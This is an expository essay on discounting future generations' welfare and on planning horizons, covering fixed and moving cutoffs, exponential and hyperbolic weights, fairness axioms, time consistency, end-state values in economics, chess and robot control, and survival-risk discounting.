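The match works for a project that yields the same benefit every year for ever. Suppose instead that the benefit starts at 1 unit and grows by 1 percent a year. The planner with the fifty-year cutoff adds up the first fifty years of benefits and values the project at 64.5 units. The exponential planner with a rate of 2.04 percent values it at 98, because much of the growth comes after year 50, and would need a rate of about 2.6 percent to value it at 64.5. The table gives the rate at which the two planners would agree on the value of various projects.

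| Benefits of the project | Matching constant rate |
|---|---|
| Equal every year for ever | 2.04% |
| Growing by 1% a year for ever | 2.6% |
| Shrinking by 1% a year for ever | 1.6% |
| One benefit in year 40 | 0% |
| One benefit in year 60 | Infinite |
| Two equal benefits, in years 40 and 60 | 1.4% |

No constant discount rate can reproduce all of the cutoff planner's choices. The planner is indifferent between one unit of welfare in year 10 and one unit in year 40, which requires a rate of zero. But the planner also prefers one unit in year 40 to a billion units in year 60, while anyone with a rate of zero would prefer the billion.

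Jamison and Jamison explain the mismatch by separating two properties that a constant rate combines. The amount of discounting is 1 divided by the total weight, so a fifty-year cutoff discounts by 2 percent. (They treat time as continuous, which is why the figure is not 2.04.) The speed of discounting depends on how early the weight falls. To measure it, they calculate the average date of the weight, as if each year's weight were a mass on the arm of a balance and the average were the point where the arm would balance. They then divide the total weight by this average date:

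speed = total weight / average date of the weight

Exponential weights with a total of 50 have an average date of year 50, so their speed is 1. The fifty-year cutoff has the same total but an average date of year 25, so its speed is 2. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1+0.02t)² also have a total of 50, but they shrink so slowly that their average date is infinite and their speed is 0.

Jamison and Jamison prove that no procedure can have a speed above 2. For a given total weight, a planner makes the average date as early as possible by giving each year the maximum weight of 1, starting with the first, until the total runs out, which produces a cutoff. For its total weight, a cutoff is therefore the most extreme form of discounting in the opposite direction from hyperbolic discounting. Jamison and Jamison also show that the speed is at least 1 when the discount rate rises over time and at most 1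 when it falls. Mogensen and Lloyd defend weights that level off, which means the discount rate falls, whereas a cutoff's rate jumps from zero to infinity.

How fast the weights fall determines which people lose weight. The exponential planner with a factor of 0.98 gives about 36 percent of its total weight to people living at step 50 or later. The planner with the cutoff gives all of that share to people inside the horizon instead.

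The two kinds of weights can also lead to very different plans. Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development*, considers a renewable resource, such as a forest, that people value both for its timber and for its existence. If a planner gives equal weight to every year up to a fixed cutoff, the best plan uses up the forest by the end, but a longer horizon means that the plan spends more of its time near the highest level of welfare that people could sustain for ever. With a constant positive discount rate, the best plan settles permanently at a smaller forest and lower welfare. A forester with a 500-year cutoff would keep the forest near its best size for most of that time and then fell it, while one with the matching rate of 0.2 percent would keep a slightly smaller forest for ever.

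### Two tests of fairness and one of influence

Economists often judge a way of ranking futures by whether it satisfies conditions called axioms. Anonymity requires that swapping the welfare of two generations leaves a future's rank unchanged. The Pareto axiom requires that a change count as an improvement if it makes at least one generation better off and none worse off.

Suppose the generation at step 49 has 5 units of welfare and the one at step 51 has 3. A planner who adds up welfare without discounting gets 8, even if the two generations swap places. With exponential weights and γ = 0.98, the swap lowers their combined value from 2.93 to 2.90, which violates anonymity. A cutoff at T = 50 also violates anonymity, since the swap lowers the value from 5 to 3. If the generation at step 51 gains 1 unit and nobody loses, the undiscounted total rises by 1 and the exponential total by 0.36,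 as strong Pareto requires. The total with the cutoff doesn't change, so the cutoff violates strong Pareto as well.

Exponential weights do less well on another axiom, which Chichilnisky (1996) introduced in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* to describe a concern for sustainability. The axiom rules out a "dictatorship of the present". A planner's method is such a dictatorship if, whenever it ranks future A above future B, there is a generation after which no change to either future could reverse the ranking. A cutoff is a dictatorship in this sense because nothing from step T on can affect any ranking.

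Chichilnisky shows that every discounted sum is one too, if each generation's welfare has upper and lower limits. Suppose the limits are 1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.98, and A's discounted sum is 1 unit higher than B's. The weights from step 228 on add up to just under half a unit. Even if welfare from then on fell to 0 in A and rose to 1 in B, A would still have the higher sum. If A's sum were only 0.01 units higher, the same would be true from step 456.

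With exponential weights, the welfare of more distant people can affect the choice when the options are more evenly matched, but with a cutoff the horizon stays at step 50 however evenly matched they are. The upper limit to welfare makes no difference with a cutoff, but the exponential result depends on it, because without the limit a large enough benefit at step 1,000 could reverse the ranking.

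Chichilnisky also rules out a dictatorship of the future, in which the ranking gives no weight to any finite number of early generations, as happens when futures are ranked by long-run average welfare. Chichilnisky avoids both dictatorships by combining a discounted sum, which gives every generation some weight, with a term for welfare in the extremely long run. Adding such a term to a cutoff would not be enough, because the planner would care about the first fifty generations and the infinitely distant future but give no weight to any particular generation in between.

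### Why endless sums fail

If the future ends at a known step, an undiscounted sum satisfies both anonymity and Pareto and can compare any two futures. If the future is endless, a planner could try to divide a fixed total weight equally, giving each of N generations a weight of 1/N, but every generation's weight shrinks towards zero as N grows. If each generation instead keeps a weight of 1, total welfare may be infinite. A future in which everyone has 2 units of welfare then has the same infinite total as one in which everyone has 1, although everyone in it is better off.

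The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) illustrates the problem with an example attributed to the mathematician David Gale. An endless series of generations must share a cake that neither spoils nor grows, and each extra mouthful does a person less good than the one before. Moving some cake from a generation with more to one with less can improve any unequal division. But the only equal division among infinitely many generations gives everyone nothing, which is the worst outcome, so there is no best plan.

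Discounting determines how to divide the cake. Suppose the cake weighs 100 ounces and halving a person's slice always reduces their welfare by the same amount. A planner who discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.98 per generation gives the first generation 2 ounces and each later generation 2 percent of what remains, so about 36 ounces are left after fifty generations. A planner with a cutoff at T = 50 gives 2 ounces to each of the first fifty generations and nothing to later generations.

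Arrow described a similar problem with investment. Suppose that for every unit the first generation gives up, each of infinitely many later generations receives a small fixed amount. If the planner doesn't discount, every extra sacrifice short of the first generation's whole income brings an infinite return, so it is always better to sacrifice a little more.

The problem in these examples also arises for methods that don't add up welfare. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) studied which sets of axioms imply impatience. One of his results, which he credited to the economist Menahem Yaari, concerns methods that give each endless future a numerical score. Such a method can't treat all generations equally if it satisfies the Pareto axiom and is continuous, meaning that similar futures get similar scores.

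Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can satisfy both anonymity and Pareto, even if the score doesn't have to be continuous. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) states that this holds if there are at least two possible levels of welfare.

A proof needs only two kinds of generation, well off and badly off. We can give each generation a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction belongs to one of them. For any number p between 0 and 1, there is then a possible future in which exactly the generations with fractions below p are well off. Making one more generation well off must raise the score, by the Pareto axiom, so there is a gap between the scores before and after the change.

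The same steps with a larger number, q, give another gap. Infinitely many generations have fractions between p and q, and all of them are well off in q's future but not in p's. If the generation that gained in p's future is badly off in q's, we can swap it with one of these, and by anonymity the score stays the same. Everyone who is well off in p's improved future is then also well off in q's future, along with infinitely many others. By the Pareto axiom, q's future therefore has a higher score than p's improved future, even before its own improvement, so the two gaps don't overlap. Each gap must contain at least one fraction that no other gap contains. But Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there are not enough fractions for all the gaps.

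Some researchers have responded by weakening the Pareto axiom. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* reports that requiring a higher score only when infinitely many generations gain does not weaken the axiom enough, but requiring one only when every generation gains can work. For example, if welfare comes in whole numbers from zero upwards, a planner can score each future by its worst-off generation. Swapping generations doesn't change that score, and it rises if every generation gains. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) also looks for scores that keep anonymity and as much of the Pareto axiom as possible.

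A cutoff also satisfies the weakened axiom, since a gain for everyone includes a gain for people inside the horizon. But scoring by the worst-off generation satisfies it without violating anonymity, so a cutoff isn't mathematically necessary. The method's obvious fault is that it ignores gains to anyone who isn't among the worst off.

### Comparing futures without a total

The theorem concerns numerical scores, but a planner can compare two futures without scoring either. In 1965 the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed a way to do this, known as the overtaking criterion. The planner keeps a running total of welfare for each future. Future A is at least as good as future B if, from some point on, A's total is never below B's. For example, suppose every generation has 1 unit of welfare in both futures, except that the first generation in A has 2. Both totals grow forever, but A's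 is always 1 unit ahead, so A is better.

Each running total is the value that a planner with a cutoff at that step would calculate. The overtaking criterion therefore ranks one action above another only if every sufficiently late cutoff gives the same ranking. A planner with a limited horizon can check whether the cutoff matters by extending it. If going from 50 steps to 60, 100 or 1,000 never changes which action comes out best, the cutoff is probably harmless. If the best action does change, the result depends on the choice of T.

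The overtaking criterion satisfies anonymity, because swapping the welfare of two generations leaves the running totals equal once both generations have passed. It also satisfies the Pareto axiom, because a gain for one generation, with the others unchanged, puts that future's total permanently ahead. But it cannot compare every pair of futures. Suppose welfare in successive generations runs 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on in A, and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on in B. The running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 for A and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 for B. The lead changes with every generation, so neither future overtakes the other. A planner with a cutoff could rank them, but the ranking would depend on whether the cutoff included an odd or an even number of generations.

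| Method | Anonymity | Pareto | Can compare any two futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at T, future continues | No | No | Yes |
| Exponential weights, limited welfare | No | Yes | Yes |
| Undiscounted sum, known last step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undiscounted sum, endless future | Breaks down if totals are infinite | Breaks down if totals are infinite | No |
| Overtaking criterion | Yes | Yes | No |

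Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no numerical score can reproduce the overtaking criterion's rankings, so no formula can fill in the missing comparisons and keep the rest. Other methods can settle some of those comparisons. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations*, describe Adam Jonsson and Mark Voorneveld's proposal to compare futures with exponential weights and let the discount factor γ approach 1. The difference in value between the two alternating futures is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which shrinks to zero, so this method ranks them equally. But Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that it can't compare every pair either, and that none of these methods deals satisfactorily with Gale's cake.

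### Whether convergence justifies a cutoff

Arrow thought that these results, especially those of the economist Tjalling Koopmans, were a "crushing answer" to anyone who wanted to treat all generations equally. He argued that people can hardly have a duty to follow a moral principle that can't produce a consistent ranking. Chichilnisky and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think it matters that a method can rank all options, because a planner without a complete ranking may behave unpredictably as decisions unfold. But they don't think an endless horizon is a good enough reason to abandon equal treatment. They also note that Koopmans began by studying how consumers choose between dates in their own lives, and that Diamond later told Stern that these results should not settle whether to discount future generations.

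Even if Arrow is right that some departure from equality is unavoidable, his argument doesn't favour a cutoff. Exponential weights give a finite total and satisfy the Pareto axiom, which a cutoff violates, so a planner who chooses a cutoff gives up more than the theorems require. The argument also doesn't determine where the cutoff should be, since the total is finite whether the horizon is fifty steps or fifty billion. Dasgupta made the same point about tiny discount rates.

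Convergence also matters less in practice because planners usually need only the difference in welfare between two options. Saving the stranger who will die at step 49 instead of the one who will die at step 51 changes welfare in a limited number of years. Everything else cancels out, so the difference is finite even if humanity lasts for ever, and a planner can't use infinite totals to justify ignoring the later death. The same applies to the toxic pipe and to any other choice whose effects eventually end.

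The problem arises for choices that permanently change the world, such as how much capital to leave to later generations. A cutoff makes the calculation possible but leaves the planner without guidance on what should remain at the horizon, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a reason for Ramsey's assumption of an endless future. A planner who stops at year T can't justify leaving any particular amount without some view of what happens after T.

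## Fixed cutoffs, moving cutoffs and end-state values

A fifty-year planning horizon can have a fixed or a moving cutoff. Suppose a council draws up a plan in 2026. With a fixed cutoff, it ignores effects after 2076 every time it revises the plan, so by 2066 it looks only ten years ahead. With a moving cutoff, it always looks fifty years ahead, so in 2066 it considers effects up to 2116. Both cutoffs give the same weights in 2026, but they can lead to different decisions later, and they need different justifications.

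### Which plans last

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, pointed out that a person can weight a future pleasure by its distance or by its date. Someone looking forward to champagne on 26 September may value it as they do because it is three months away or because that day is their birthday. A weight based on distance changes as the day approaches, while one based on the date stays the same. The distinction matters to anyone who can reconsider a decision, but not to someone who decides once and for all.

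Strotz asked which weights would lead a person who keeps reconsidering a plan to confirm it, provided nothing unexpected happens. If the weights depend only on distance from now, only exponential weights do this. Suppose a planner decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. Those years are one and two steps away, so the decision depends on the ratio of their weights, w(2)/w(1). In 1957 the same years are zero steps and one step away, so the ratio becomes w(1)/w(0). If the two ratios differ, the planner will want to change the division. To rule this out at every date, each weight must be the same multiple of the one before, which gives w(t) = γᵗ. This includes γ = 1, which means no discounting.

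Hyperbolic weights fail this test, for the reason Ramsey noticed. A planner using the weights 1/(1+0.02t) has to choose between 100 units of welfare at step 50 and 101.5 units at step 51. At first the planner intends to wait, because the discount rate between those steps is 1 percent. By step 50 that rate has risen to 2 percent, and the planner takes the 100 units.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) dropped the assumption that weights depend only on distance and let the planner have an entirely different list of weights at each step. They proved that the planner never has reason to reverse a plan, whatever choices it faces, if and only if each later list is a constant multiple of the original one over the remaining steps.

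Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every option by that number, so the ranking stays the same. To prove the converse, suppose the relative weight of two dates changes. We can then pick two rewards, one at each date, that were equally valuable under the original weights but aren't under the new ones. If we slightly increase the one that is now worth less, the planner will choose it at first and reject it later.

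A fixed cutoff at step 50 meets this condition. Every remaining step keeps the weight it had at the start, so the constant is 1 and the planner never reverses a plan. A moving cutoff fifty steps ahead fails. At step 0, the planner gives step 49 a weight of 1 and step 50 a weight of 0. At step 1, it gives both a weight of 1, and multiplying 0 by a constant cannot give 1. Exponential weights meet the condition because after three steps the planner has divided every remaining weight by γ³.

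However, consistency is a weak reason to favor a planning rule. A planner that ignored everyone alive in odd-numbered years would also be consistent, as long as it always ignored the same years.

### Postponing for ever

Lattimore and Hutter give a simple example of how badly a moving cutoff can go wrong. At each step, a planner can either stop and collect a one-time reward or wait and receive nothing. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, always growing but never reaching 1. The planner gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to anything later.

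| Step | Reward for stopping now | Reward for stopping at the next step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 2/3 | Wait, intending to stop at the second step |
| Second | 2/3 | 3/4 | Wait, intending to stop at the third step |
| Third | 3/4 | 4/5 | Wait, intending to stop at the fourth step |
| Hundredth | 100/101 | 101/102 | Wait, intending to stop at the next step |

The planner never stops, so it receives nothing. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because with a moving cutoff of fifty steps, the largest reward in view is always 49 steps away. A planner that considered only the current step would do better, because it would take the reward of 1/2 immediately.

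An exponential planner with a factor of 0.98 waits six times and then collects 7/8. Waiting once more would increase the reward by about 1.6 percent, less than the discount rate of 2.04 percent. The planner's relative weights never change, so it reaches the same conclusion whenever it reconsiders. A planner with a fixed cutoff at step 50 also stops, at the last step it counts, and collects 50/51.

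Strotz was mainly interested in people who overvalue the immediate future, such as those who keep resolving to start saving next month. The planner in this example has the opposite fault. It is perfectly patient within its horizon, so it will always accept one more delay for a slightly larger reward.

The trouble arises partly because the offer never closes. Even a planner who gave every step full weight forever would have no best plan, since stopping one step later would always be better. If the offer closed after a thousand steps, the planner with the two-step cutoff would wait until the end and collect the largest reward, just as a planner with no cutoff would. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth and that inconsistency seldom causes them serious problems, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

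They also prove that nearly consistent weights lead to only small losses. Suppose an exponential planner with a discount factor of 0.98 ignores everything 500 or more steps ahead. The weights it leaves out add up to about 0.002, compared with a total of 50, so its changes of mind can make the outcome only slightly worse by its original standards. An undiscounted moving cutoff has no such guarantee, because each new step enters the calculation with a weight of 1, however long the horizon.

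A planner that foresees its changes of mind can do better. In the example, if it expects to stop at the next step, it should wait for the larger reward. If it expects to wait at the next step, it should stop now, because waiting would bring nothing within its horizon. Two patterns are therefore stable: stopping at every odd-numbered step, or stopping at every even-numbered one. At the first step the planner prefers the second pattern, which gives a reward of 2/3 after waiting one step.

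Strotz called this strategy consistent planning and contrasted it with precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices. His examples of precommitment include Christmas savings clubs, which people join despite poor returns. Either strategy would solve the problem for the planner in the example, but a planner needs them only because it expects to prefer a different plan later.

### Which cutoff could be a moral view

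In the earlier example, a stranger will die at step 51 unless the planner acts. Under a moving cutoff fifty steps ahead, the death has a weight of 0 today and 1 two steps from now. Neither the stranger nor the danger has changed by then, and the planner may have known every detail from the beginning. Someone who held this as a moral view would have to believe that the stranger's death does not matter today but will matter in two steps.

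Exponential weights also rise as an event approaches, in this case from 0.36 to 0.37. But the planner's weights on all other future events rise in the same proportion, so its choices between them stay the same. The planner would make the same choices if it gave each calendar date a permanent weight. Permanent weights can't reproduce a moving cutoff, because the cutoff changes the importance of one future event relative to another as time passes.

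Strotz described a single person over time as "an infinity of individuals", so Mogensen's defence of changing priorities in societies could also apply to individual planners. But that defence covers only gradual changes, and a moving cutoff raises a stranger's weight from 0 to 1 in a single step.

A fixed cutoff avoids this oddity by excluding the same people permanently. If the date is 2076, the planner of 2026 ignores a poisoning in 2077, and so does the planner of 2075, who could meet the victims. Someone could hold this view without ever changing their mind, but they would have to explain what is special about 2076. The only good explanations are facts about the world, such as a satellite burning up that year, in which case the cutoff leaves nobody out.

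A fixed cutoff also creates a practical difficulty, because once the planner reaches it, every remaining option has a value of zero and the planner has no basis for choosing. Lattimore and Hutter add that a fixed cutoff requires the planner to know its lifetime in advance.

A moving cutoff looks more like a limit of method. A council whose forecasts are useless beyond fifty years could say that it doesn't consider later years unimportant and will take each one into account once it comes within the horizon.

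This defence works only if the planner can still act when the effect enters the planning horizon. Two steps after burying waste in a container that will fail at step 51, the engineer will count the poisoned village in full. By then, digging up the container may be impossible, or may cost far more than burying a better one would have.

A planner with a moving cutoff can keep rejecting an action because its benefits always fall beyond the horizon. Suppose oak trees take sixty years to provide any benefit, and a council always looks fifty years ahead. Whenever the council considers planting, the benefits are sixty years away and have a weight of 0, so it never plants an oak. Because it never changes its mind, it has no abandoned plan to alert it to the mistake. A planner who adopts a moving cutoff only as a method therefore has to look separately for actions whose effects take longer than the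 horizon to arrive.

### A horizon for an ideal agent

Even an agent with unlimited computing power can need a horizon, so limited computing power cannot be the only reason for having one. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) described such an agent, AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter called the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model.

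If the agent's lifetime is known, a fixed cutoff at the end of it gives the right answer. Usually it isn't known, partly because people decide how long to run a program based on how well it performs. If the agent has a constant chance of surviving each step, exponential weights are appropriate. But Hutter objects that a discount factor γ introduces its own arbitrary time scale of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 50 steps when γ is 0.98.

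Another possibility is a horizon that grows with the agent's age. Hutter suggests that people aged k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. Weights such as 1/k², where k counts steps from the agent's creation, produce a growing horizon. The weight takes about four steps to halve from step 10 and about 414 from step 1,000. Because each step's weight never changes, these weights also satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition, even though the agent becomes more farsighted over time. Hutter finds the idea appealing in practice but is uncomfortable about limiting the agent's foresight from the outset.

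Removing the horizon can be worse. Hutter imagines an agent that earns n² days of holiday by working n days in a row, and gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for ten days and then rest for a hundred. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would give it only about 73 days of rest. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before resting. In the limit of an infinite lifetime, it never stops working and gets no reward.

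Economists had already met the same problem in models of saving. Chakravarty (1960), in *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program*, examined a model by Jan Tinbergen in which a nation chooses how much to consume and invest. There is a best plan for any finite horizon, but as the horizon lengthens, the best plan puts off consumption above subsistence for longer and longer. In the limit, the nation lives at subsistence for ever, which is the worst path the model allows.

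Hutter left open whether the exact horizon might hardly matter, if it is very large and simple to describe, or might be a central problem for any system that plans. Unlimited computing power therefore doesn't settle how far ahead to look. But the difficulty comes from endless opportunities to gain by waiting, which are no reason to think that later rewards are worth less.

### Valuing what remains at the cutoff

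A planner can stop its detailed calculation at step T and still account for later consequences by adding an end-state value, which is an estimate of how good or bad everything after T will be. Economists, game programmers and engineers have all used some version of end-state values.

In economic planning, a plain cutoff gives a planner no reason to build a factory in the final year, because the factory would produce nothing until the plan is over. Porter (1970), in *Terminal-Year Investment in Finite-Horizon Planning Models*, remarked that investment in such a model looks incongruous. Planners usually got round this by requiring a certain amount of capital to remain at the end, or by tying investment in the last year to output in that year. Porter found that these rules were varied and arbitrary, and that whether a plan appeared feasible depended heavily on which rule the planners chose.

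Chakravarty explained that the arbitrariness is hard to avoid because the best finite plan depends on both T and the value the planner puts on the capital left at T, and nothing that happens before T can determine that value. He still thought that a finite plan with a requirement for final capital was the most acceptable approach in practice, because planners know so little about distant technology and preferences.

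*Optimal savings with finite planning horizon* (Chakravarty 1962) examines how much the length of the horizon and the required final capital matter. Dutta (1991), in *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan*, reports that in the cases Chakravarty calculated, consumption early in the plan responded more to the horizon than to the final capital. Maneschi then used different numbers in the same model and found that the final capital could matter a great deal.

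William Brock proved a more general result in 1971. As Dutta describes it, in a broad class of models with a single good, lengthening the horizon raises investment in every period of the original plan, even if the planner requires no capital to be left at the end. Once the horizon is long enough, extending it further barely changes the choices for the first few periods. A planner who acts only on those periods and then plans again can therefore sometimes do without a good end-state value. But Dutta notes that no general result says how long the horizon must be, and that the theorem would have little practical use if stabilizing three periods required a horizon of three million periods.

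### Estimates in games and machines

In chess, only the result matters, and it usually lies far beyond any possible search. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical forty-move game could unfold in about 10^120 ways. A machine checking one of them every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program that searched a few moves ahead and gave everything later a weight of zero would rate most moves equally.

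Shannon proposed that a chess program score the position at which its search stops. The score would count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with smaller adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program would then choose the move leading to the best score, assuming that the opponent always replies as well as possible. The points matter only as evidence about who will win.

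Some games have an exact score for each position. In Nim, where players take turns removing matches from piles, a short calculation shows whether a position is won or lost. A machine with a horizon of only one move can play perfectly by applying this calculation to each position it can reach, because the result already accounts for the rest of the game.

Chess has no such formula, and a rough score can mislead badly if the search stops at the wrong moment. Suppose White captures Black's queen and Black can immediately recapture. A program that stops after White's move records a 9-point advantage that will vanish on the next move. Shannon proposed continuing the search until the exchanges were over, so that the cutoff depended on the position rather than on a set number of moves.

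Many current systems learn their end-state values from experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes TD-MPC2, a planner that generates many sequences of its next few actions and predicts the results of each with a learned model. For each sequence, it adds the predicted rewards to an estimate of the reward that would follow the last action. It carries out only the first action before planning again, so its cutoff moves. An earlier system, PETS, had no end-state value, so it had to plan further ahead to account for distant rewards, which allowed prediction errors to accumulate.

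*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a robot steering round an obstacle. Two routes look equally good within the robot's planning horizon, but beyond it one leads through a puddle that would reduce the robot's reward. The robot avoids the puddle because the learned estimate for that route is lower.

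### When the estimate is wrong

A numerical example shows how an end-state value affects the moral question. Suppose a village can fish a lake that will dry up in a hundred years whatever anyone does. Heavy fishing gives 3 units of welfare a year for fifty years and leaves no fish. Light fishing gives 2 units a year for the whole century. If every year counts equally, heavy fishing gives 150 units in total and light fishing gives 200. The table shows the results if the planner stops its detailed calculation at year 50 and values the state of the lake at that point in different ways.

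| End-state value | Heavy fishing | Light fishing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 100 | Heavy |
| Accurate: 0 for the empty lake, 100 for the stocked one | 150 | 200 | Light |
| 40 percent of the true value | 150 | 140 | Heavy |
| 30 units too low for both lakes | 120 | 170 | Light |

With an accurate end-state value, the planner gets the same totals as one who calculates all hundred years. The planner has a finite horizon but discounts nothing, because the value of the stocked lake includes the full benefit to people who fish after year 50. The general result is familiar in engineering. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) states that a plan with the correct end-state value matches the best infinite-horizon plan, even with a horizon of one step, if no separate constraints apply after the horizon.

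If the planner values the stocked lake at only 40 units, it chooses heavy fishing again. Someone who knew exactly how much fish later villagers would catch, but gave their welfare a weight of 0.4, would make the same choice. The planner switches to heavy fishing when its estimate falls below 50 units. An estimate above 100 would in effect give later villagers more weight than present ones.

An error that is equal for every option does no harm, as the last row shows. The planner goes wrong when it misjudges the difference between the states its options leave behind. The neglect is likely to return when one option does damage that the estimate leaves out. For example, a planner might value the lake by the price of the surrounding land and miss the loss of the fish.

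In some machines, planning further ahead reduces the effect of errors in the end-state value. Banerjee and colleagues multiply that value by γⁿ, where n is the number of steps planned. With a discount factor γ of 0.98 and fifty steps, an error changes the total by only 36 percent of the error's size. But the discount factor shrinks correct estimates as well as mistaken ones, so a planner who gives all welfare equal weight can't rely on it to reduce errors. A longer search helps that planner only if it replaces guesses with better predictions.

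The value a machine learns to estimate may also include a discount rate. If a system learns the value of future rewards discounted at 2 percent a step, and its estimate is perfect, its short plan will agree with a long plan discounted at the same rate. Later rewards still count for less because of the discounting, but the cutoff doesn't reduce their weight any further.

Learning a good estimate can also be hard. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) points out that existing methods tend to need extensive training or a map, which may not be available in unfamiliar terrain. A government valuing the world of 2076 has even less to learn from, since it can't try a policy many times and observe the results.

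When a plan includes an end-state value, whether the planner is discounting later people's welfare therefore depends on how it arrived at that value, not on the horizon. A planner who knows that the stocked lake is worth 100 units to later villagers but enters 40 is discounting their welfare, even though its formula contains no discount rate. If it enters 40 because of an honest mistake about the fish, it is not discounting anyone's welfare.

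## Discounting for the chance that the future never comes

An end-state value of zero is accurate if nothing happens after the horizon. More often, a planner knows that a process will end but not when. Later welfare then matters fully if it occurs, but it may not, so the planner multiplies each step's welfare by the chance of reaching that step. The resulting weights can be identical to those of a planner who values later welfare less.

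### From a hazard to a discount factor

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting beside a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat everything. The ripe berries will feed the bird equally well whenever they are ready, but the longer they take, the more likely the crows are to eat them first. The bird should therefore discount the berries at the hazard rate of the crows' arrival.

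To see why this matches ordinary discounting, suppose that a process has a chance γ of continuing from each step to the next, so that the hazard rate is 1 − γ. Step 0 is certain to occur. The chance of reaching step 1 is γ, the chance of reaching step 2 is γ × γ, and the chance of reaching step t is γᵗ. If the process reaches step t, it produces welfare u(t), which the planner counts in full. If not, that step adds nothing. The expected welfare at step t is therefore γᵗ × u(t), and adding up all the steps gives

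expected total = u(0) + γ × u(1) + γ² × u(2) + …

A planner who discounted by γ and was sure that the process would never end would calculate exactly the same sum.

With γ = 0.98 and one unit of welfare per step, both planners get a total of 50. For the planner who allows for risk, this is the average number of steps that will occur. But few such processes last close to 50 steps. About 64 percent end before step 50, and 13 percent reach step 100.

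Economists usually trace the idea to Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). Yaari multiplied the satisfaction a consumer would get at each age by the chance of being alive at that age, and discounted separately for impatience. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* drops the discount for impatience, so the risk of death is the only reason for discounting.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the equivalent result for programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards, and credit it to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook. Their examples of a process that may end at random include a robot that might be shut down and an engine that a natural disaster might destroy. They distinguish a discount factor that represents a real chance of ending from one that a programmer adds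 to a problem with no such chance.

### Weights as forecasts

The calculation also works in reverse. Under Jamison and Jamison's broad definition of discounting, the weights start at 1, never increase, and never fall below 0. Any such list of weights could be a forecast of how likely each step is to occur. The chance that the process ends between two consecutive steps is the difference between their weights, and the hazard rate is that difference divided by the earlier weight.

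| Weights | Matching belief about the ending | Chance of reaching step 51 | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at T = 50 | Certain to come just before step 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.98 | Has a 2 percent chance of coming at each step | 0.36 | 50 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+0.02t) | Has a constant chance of unknown size, averaging 2 percent | 0.50 | Infinite |
| 1 at every step | Never comes | 1 | Infinite |

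Exponential weights represent a belief in a constant hazard of known size. If the planner is right about the hazard, it learns nothing from surviving, so it forecasts the next fifty steps the same way at step 0 and at step 1,000.

The cutoff has the same total weight but treats the chance of getting past step 50 as zero, where the exponential planner puts it at 36 percent. Even slight doubt about when the process will end makes a large difference. A planner who thinks the end is equally likely to come at any time between steps 40 and 60 should give step 51 a weight of 0.45. One who is 99 percent sure that the end comes at step 50 should still give step 51 a weight of 0.01, so a billion deaths at step 51 would count as much as ten million at step 49.

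A moving cutoff can't be a survival forecast. The planner would have to be certain at step 0 that everything ends just before step 50, and certain at step 1 that everything ends just before step 51. It never doubted that it would reach step 1, so reaching it gives the planner no reason to change the forecast.

Weights that level off above zero would imply a belief that the process may never end. Mogensen's minimum weight of 1/500 would correspond to a 1 in 500 chance that humanity lasts for ever, although he proposed it for reasons unrelated to survival.

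### When nobody knows the hazard

In 1998, Peter Sozou showed that hyperbolic weights can also express a belief about risk. They suit someone who thinks the hazard is constant but doesn't know how large it is.

Suppose a planner thinks a hazard of 1 percent per step and a hazard of 3 percent are equally likely. The average is 2 percent, but the chance of survival is soon higher than it would be with a known hazard of 2 percent. The chance of reaching step 200 is 0.134 with the low hazard and 0.002 with the high one, for an average of 0.068. With a known hazard of 2 percent, it would be 0.018. A process that has lasted 200 steps almost certainly had the low hazard, so a planner who has survived that long should expect a hazard of about 1.03 percent from then on.

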